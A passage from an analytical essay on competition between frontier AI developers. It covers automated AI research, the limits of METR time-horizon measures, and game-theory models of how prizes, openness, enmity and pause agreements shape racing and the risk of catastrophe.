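There is some reason to think it did. Epoch AI has found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy because a computer can check each answer and reward the model for correct ones. Choosing which research project to start is harder to teach this way, since the result may take months and may still be unclear.

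### Rivals automate too

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than coding and experimentation because of bottlenecks elsewhere.

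OpenAI's agents were much better at some parts of the job than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the company's November figures. The agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. People still had to do or fix a lot of the work.

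Automation may favour the richest developers because AI agents need chips. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. At that daily rate, one researcher's agents would cost $8.4 million a year, more than 40 times the top salary for a junior research scientist at DeepSeek. A developer with more money can buy more research this way without waiting to find and train people. But chips that are running agents can't also run experiments or serve customers, so the developer has to choose which of these to cut back.

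A follower whose own model is poor at research could still automate its research by renting coding agents from a leading developer or running a good open-weight model. This gives part of the leader's speedup to everyone who can pay for it. But if Anthropic's unreleased models are much better at research than the ones it sells, a rival using the public version will do research faster than before but still more slowly than Anthropic.

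Leaks matter more when the model does research, because anyone who steals the weights also gets an automated researcher to work on the next model. A ten-month lead could disappear in a day, though the original developer would still have its larger supply of chips.

### Longer tasks and real advantages

METR's time horizon is a useful measure of AI progress, but twice the time horizon doesn't mean twice the research, revenue or military power. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A ratio of 2.2 between two developers' horizons could mean a small difference in ability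 or a large one, depending on how long the horizons are.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. A large systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The estimated ratio for a four-month lag therefore stays between about 2.0 and 2.4, even if the leader's true horizon is 12 or 60 hours instead of 27.

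METR also tested work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are narrow examples, and METR found that models were improving at hard-to-score tasks. But designing a good test is part of AI research, so models that can't do it still need people to tell them what to work on.

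Work inside the companies looks harder still for AI models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50. The extrapolation for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, while the tasks the companies' models could do reliably took about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, a 133-fold and a 177-fold gap. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gap was still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

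Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on benchmarks much tidier than real work. The figures make it harder to believe that AI will soon run a whole research programme alone. But they don't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, because people can get a lot of research done with agents that often fail if they can check the work quickly. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, and Anthropic may be ahead of the two companies Naam studied, though it hasn't published comparable data.

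To turn a research lead into economic dominance, a developer also needs customers who will pay for the better model and chips to run it. Even if the model can design a better chip in an afternoon, a factory still has to make that chip, and rivals keep their existing customers, factories and money in the meantime. A leader could make enormous profits and still be far from dominating the world economy.

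Military dominance would also require weapons, people trained to use them and some defence against nuclear retaliation. A government that took over the leading developer could achieve this sooner than the company alone, because it already has an army and can order factories to cooperate. Cyberattacks are the most likely shortcut, since software can find a weakness, attack it and spread without new hardware. Claude Mythos Preview was already far better than GLM-5.2 at turning software flaws into working attacks. But a country under attack can disconnect its systems or respond with ordinary weapons, so a few months' lead in hacking would be a dangerous advantage but not necessarily a decisive one.

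## How expected returns affect the incentive to race

If developers can keep little of the value their AI creates, companies have less reason to start developing advanced AI, but those already doing it won't necessarily slow down. A company deciding whether to enter compares its expected profit with what it would earn elsewhere. Once it has signed chip contracts and hired researchers, it compares winning with losing, and losing may cost it a lot.

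Economists often describe this as a contest in which

*chance of winning = own spending ÷ everyone's spending*

Suppose two equally good firms compete, and winning is worth $100 million while losing is worth nothing. Each firm spends $25 million, a quarter of the difference in value between winning and losing. At that point, spending another $1 million would raise a firm's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about $1 million, so the firm has no reason to spend more.

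Now suppose winning pays only $30 million and losing costs $70 million. The gap is still $100 million, so each firm still spends $25 million, but each now expects to lose $45 million. A firm that could stay out at no loss would do so, but a firm that would lose $70 million by giving up is better off racing.

| Payoff from winning | Payoff from losing | Each firm spends | Each firm's expected result |
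|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 | $25 million | +$25 million |
| $30 million | −$70 million | $25 million | −$45 million |
| $30 million | 0 | $7.5 million | +$7.5 million |

Lower returns slow the committed firms only in the last row, where the gap between winner and loser shrinks. Copying can shrink this gap because the loser gets to use much of what the winner discovers. The gap widens when customers switch quickly to a better model. Anthropic has made large commitments to buy computing that it can't cancel, so its position is probably closer to the second row than the third.

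Low returns can still slow a race by keeping firms out. With four firms and a $100 million gap between winning and losing, each firm spends about $19 million and expects to make $6.25 million. If entering costs $10 million, only three will enter. With the same entry cost, if winning pays $30 million and losing costs nothing, not even two will enter. Something like this happened in China's price war, when the startup 01.AI gave up training very large models.

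### Do leaders or followers try harder?

Arrow's 1962 paper gave a reason for market leaders to innovate less than challengers. A leader that earns $50 million a month and could earn $80 million with a breakthrough gains only $30 million from it, because the new product replaces its old one. A challenger with no sales gains the full $80 million. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the leader can have less incentive to innovate even when both are racing for the same breakthrough. If the timing is uncertain, the leader has less reason to hurry, because it keeps earning its $50 million a month until someone succeeds.

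The result can reverse for small improvements. Suppose an improvement would raise the leader's profit to $60 million, but if the challenger got it first, the two would compete and earn $15 million each. The leader then has $45 million at stake and the challenger only $15 million.

Disk drive manufacturers competed to fit more data into the same space, and whoever had the densest drive could take customers from everyone else. The economist Josh Lerner found in 1997 that firms somewhat behind the leader innovated most. Firms can also fall so far behind that they stop trying, a common result in theoretical models of patent races.

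AI leaders probably have less reason to wait than the leader in Reinganum's analysis did. A typical frontier model loses half its revenue share in about twelve weeks, so holding back its successor protects very little profit. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of Kimi K3's launch. Followers also have a cheaper option than disk-drive makers did, because they can train on a leader's outputs instead of trying to overtake it.

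### Cutting safety to finish first

In ordinary contest models, the main cost of racing is wasted money. Models of AI races also include the danger that a developer in a hurry will cause a disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The probability that the project succeeds equals that team's safety level, and failure is a disaster for everyone.

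Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0. A team gets *1 − e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is "enmity". A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the gap between winning and losing without a disaster, and it should fall if the winner's gains spread to everyone else.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses

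*safety = μ ÷ (e × number of teams)*

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Reducing safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning by an amount that doesn't depend on how many teams there are. But it does harm only if that team wins, which is less likely when there are many. More teams therefore means less safety.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. These figures apply the model's formulas with *μ* set to 2:

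| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Halving enmity reduces the danger in every case except the one where it is already zero. Knowledge increases the danger because a team has more reason to take risks when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

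These results depend on the assumption that less safety means more speed. If unsafe AI models work poorly for customers or prompt regulators to act against a developer, cutting safety may not help it win. The teams also choose only once and can't make agreements, so the model can't show whether they would slow down together.

### When firms race for something they would rather nobody built

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Putting more into safety makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

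When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win.

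Suppose four evenly matched firms race to build advanced AI. There is a 40 percent chance that the race causes a catastrophe, which would cost each firm $100 billion. Otherwise, the winner gets $100 billion. A firm that races expects to gain $15 billion from its chance of winning and lose $40 billion from catastrophe, for a net loss of $25 billion. If it drops out and the other three carry on just as dangerously, it expects to lose $40 billion. Each firm therefore races, though all four would be better off if none of them did.

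A smaller prize can end this race. If taking part costs $5 billion, a firm still races for a $100 billion prize. If the prize is $20 billion, its chance of winning is worth only $3 billion, so it drops out. Fear of catastrophe doesn't affect this decision, because in this example a single firm can't reduce that risk by leaving. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also studies races in which the players share the risk of ruin. It cites AI companies' closure of safety teams as evidence that they are minimising the cost of safety to avoid being beaten. That evidence is weak, since a company can close a team for other reasons or move its work elsewhere.

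In the Chicago model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and safety. The model therefore doesn't support simply cutting developers' resources. The result depends on the strong assumptions that being first is enormously valuable and that safety and speed compete for the same resources. If better safety research also made models more useful, firms would face a weaker trade-off between safety and speed.

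### How much does the prize matter?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify how expected returns affect the incentive to race. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race covers a "takeoff" period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field.

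A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out the value of all three. If they survive, each keeps a basic value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving a year earlier than a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5. Going slower usually reduces risk because it leaves more time for safety research before AI becomes very capable.

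Gan asks how much an extra month would have to reduce the accumulated risk before a developer accepted the delay:

*required reduction = Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

Here *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. *κ* measures how much arriving early helps, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry would own. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the required reduction is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percentage points of accumulated risk. If a common rule bound all three, 0.25 points would be enough, because no developer would lose the prize through a shared delay and the rule would reflect the danger to all of them.

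| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize half as large a share of the total | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, arriving early doesn't affect who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
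| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The second row comes closest to testing whether weak appropriability slows the race, and it shows a considerable slowdown. But this happens only if the prize shrinks relative to the rest of what the developers own. If competition halved both the prize and the value a developer keeps without winning it, *π* would stay at one half and so would the research share. The model also omits income from customers, so low margins can't leave a developer short of money.

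The numbers are much less certain than they look. Gan took the 75 percent risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then set *κ* high enough to produce that share, so it isn't surprising that the prize explains most of the speed. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* produces the assumed race.

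How much of the added risk is attributed to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after making each developer account for all the danger its own work creates closes only 39 percent. With a 25 percent risk instead of 75, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

Current sales suggest that being early might matter more than Gan assumes. By the earlier estimates, a follower a year behind would sell only about 6 percent as much as the leader at equal prices. That gives the leader odds of about 16 to 1, instead of Gan's 2.5 to 1. But a lead in this year's sales is much easier to lose than the lasting leadership in Gan's model.

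### Openness and the careful leader

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that sharing discoveries could make a race between companies more dangerous, even though it might seem to weaken their incentive to race by shrinking the prize.

Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable. In the short run, openness would let more people use the technology at low cost. In the long run, it would make a small group less likely to keep the benefits of very advanced AI to itself. Companies might invest less in research if they couldn't keep their discoveries to themselves, but they could still profit from it through lead time and complementary assets. They also need skilled staff to understand other people's discoveries.

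Close competition is dangerous because a developer needs a lead to take precautions without falling behind. Suppose an AI works, but making it safe takes another six months. A developer that is a year ahead can do that work and still finish first, but one that is three months ahead has to choose between safety and its lead. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. If many developers are close behind, at least one of them is likely to skip the precautions.

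Followers have typically caught up within three to ten months, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of a leader's head start.

*Racing to the Precipice* shows why smaller leads and smaller prizes can offset each other. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses

*safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity*

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.4. If openness halves the lead, it falls to 0.2. But if openness also lets the loser share the benefits, so that enmity falls to 0.5, safety goes back up to 0.4. Openness makes this race safer only if it reduces what the loser stands to lose by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

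Gan reaches a more optimistic result by assuming perfect openness. If every developer publishes each capability finding immediately, nobody can get ahead, and a developer that speeds up makes the AI frontier they all share more dangerous. In the model, developers slow to the same pace as they would under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and omit private research, and that foreign rivals can use them too. A developer that publishes most of its work but keeps the last step private can still win the race, which is what worries Bostrom.

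Open-weight models are even further from Gan's ideal, because developers usually publish the finished model without everything needed to build the next one. Bostrom favours openness about safety methods and developers' goals, which spreads precautions and does less to help rivals catch up.

### Do cheap open models reduce investment?

People who think open models slow the race usually cite their effect on profits. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, a forum post (jessicata, 2024), assumes that customers pay a closed developer only for what its model adds to the best free one.

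Suppose customers value the developer's current model at $50 a day, its planned model at $80 and the free model at $30. The current model earns $20 a day and the planned one would earn $50, so upgrading adds $30. If the free model improves to $40, upgrading still adds $30, because both of the developer's models earn $10 less. If the free model improves to $60, the current model earns nothing and the planned one would earn $20, so upgrading adds only $20.

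A better free model therefore always reduces the reward for entering the market, but it reduces the reward for upgrading only once it overtakes what the developer already sells. Until then, it may lower the developer's profits without slowing its development. The economic model also leaves out competition between closed developers, who might take customers from a rival that stopped improving.

Zhang and colleagues find that the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model roughly halved over the period they studied, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. They calculate that, as a result, a better model takes 51 cents of profit from rivals for each dollar of added benefit to customers, down from 74 cents. By their measure, which ignores harm to outsiders, developers were already investing too little, and open-weight models widen the shortfall.

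The same companies also face price competition. Taboga cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Taboga warns that companies that depend on selling models could lose their margins before they build other advantages, such as better distribution or private data.

Low profits haven't made the leading developers stop racing. OpenAI keeps developing new models even though its operating losses exceed its revenue. Investors can fund the race as long as they expect large profits later. If they came to believe that margins would stay low, they could suddenly stop funding it. That would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than Google or Meta, which can pay for research out of their advertising income. The race might then continue with fewer, richer companies.

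Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) argues that if open models keep catching up at a fraction of the cost, the United States and China could treat civilian AI as a global public good and stop spending so much on beating each other, though it predicts that both will continue their national security programmes. An open model may even encourage those programmes. One reply to *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* points out that a government too far behind to compete might start spending heavily once a free model brought its researchers close to the frontier.

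### Would developers stop if their rivals did?

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies why such an agreement is hard to get.

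In the model, two firms each decide when to stop developing for good. The danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead, and disappears once both have stopped. As long as another month of progress raises a firm's profits by a larger percentage than the risk it adds, the firm wants to continue regardless of what its rival does. Once that is no longer true, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

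This condition compares percentages, so a price war that halves everyone's profits doesn't change the level of risk at which firms stop racing. How readily customers switch matters more. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a leading developer with 27 percent of the market would increase its share by about 17 percent if it got one month further ahead. If its profits rose in proportion, it could want to keep racing until each month carried a 17 percent risk of disaster. This rough calculation assumes that its rivals stand still and that OpenRouter's customers are typical.

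If two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, they never race past the point where both would want to stop. If they find out only after a long delay, racing forever can become self-enforcing, because a firm gains little by stopping first. Each firm may also race if it suspects the other would never stop. Faster monitoring usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

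*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can pause development while safety research catches up, then resume. In the model, two equally advanced firms both pause when they are only slightly beyond what is safe, but race when they are far beyond it. They can still end up racing even if safety research progresses very fast. This suggests agreeing on a pause early, before the firms get so far ahead of safety research that waiting no longer seems worthwhile.

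Restraint by a single developer lowers the risk less than a rule that binds everyone. In Gan's main example, if one of three developers slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two reduce capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if the rule binds all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible promise to go slowly would make rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, that depends on the size of the prize, and if the prize is fairly small, a little restraint by one developer makes the others speed up.

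Five leading AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence on September 29, 2026. They promised internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent makes developers race harder, and capability research rises to 75 percent, the most then possible. The risk still falls to about 54 percent, so audits could reduce risk without slowing developers down.

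### Is being first overrated?

Some people think the race rests partly on a mistake about its prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in the interest of any country, including the likely winner. They start from the usual case for racing, which they represent with these payoffs to one side:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
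| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both would do better if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this model exaggerates the reward for racing alone, because the winner might not get a decisive strategic advantage. A race also makes it more likely that someone loses control of AI or that a rival attacks before it falls behind.

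Suppose these dangers reduce the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Each country then does best by matching its rival's choice, so it should hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival will. If the dangers also reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, it needs to be only 67 percent sure. The exact numbers mean little, but the example shows why inspections could work in this situation when they wouldn't in the original one.

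Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view. He expects superintelligence to give a "decisive economic and military advantage" and says the free world's survival is at stake. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". A model from the research organisation RAND weighs the benefits of being first against the risks, and it also suggests that countries will still have reasons to accelerate.

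Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a good case that people count the benefits of winning more carefully than the dangers of the race. Their argument is less useful to a government that is sure its rival won't stop, and they accept that racing may be justified in that case. A competitor can also overrate winning and still be right to fear losing. Companies have good evidence that a lead in AI sales fades quickly, but they can lose most of their customers within a year if they fall behind.

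### Security, prestige and confidence

Profit is only part of what the winner gets. Suppose a developer would earn $100 billion more by winning than by losing, and its government values having the leading AI at another $200 billion. In the simple contest with two equal sides, each side spends $75 billion. If competition cuts the commercial gain by 80 percent, to $20 billion, each side still spends $55 billion, only 27 percent less.

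Governments also make it harder for their companies to be cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release to run more tests can lose customers to a less careful one, and that countries face a similar choice if they think others aren't taking precautions.

Prestige can keep developers racing even when they expect little profit. The maker of the best open model may rush out a new one when a competitor overtakes it, even though it gives both models away. Founders of AI companies are also unusually confident that they will succeed, so they may keep going long after an outsider would have judged the expected profit too low.

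Developers may think AI is less dangerous than their critics do, or that its benefits are worth the risk. A company that expects AI to cure diseases and create enormous wealth might hurry even without competitors. But competition still affects a developer that takes the danger seriously. If its rivals would create a 10 percent risk of catastrophe without it, and joining them would raise the risk to 11 percent, it may weigh only the extra percentage point against everything it hopes to gain.

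A developer may race because it cares about safety. If it believes it would be more careful than whoever else might win, losing looks worse and it has more reason to hurry. Several developers can believe this about one another. Reliable evidence about how careful their rivals are might change their minds, but lower profits wouldn't.
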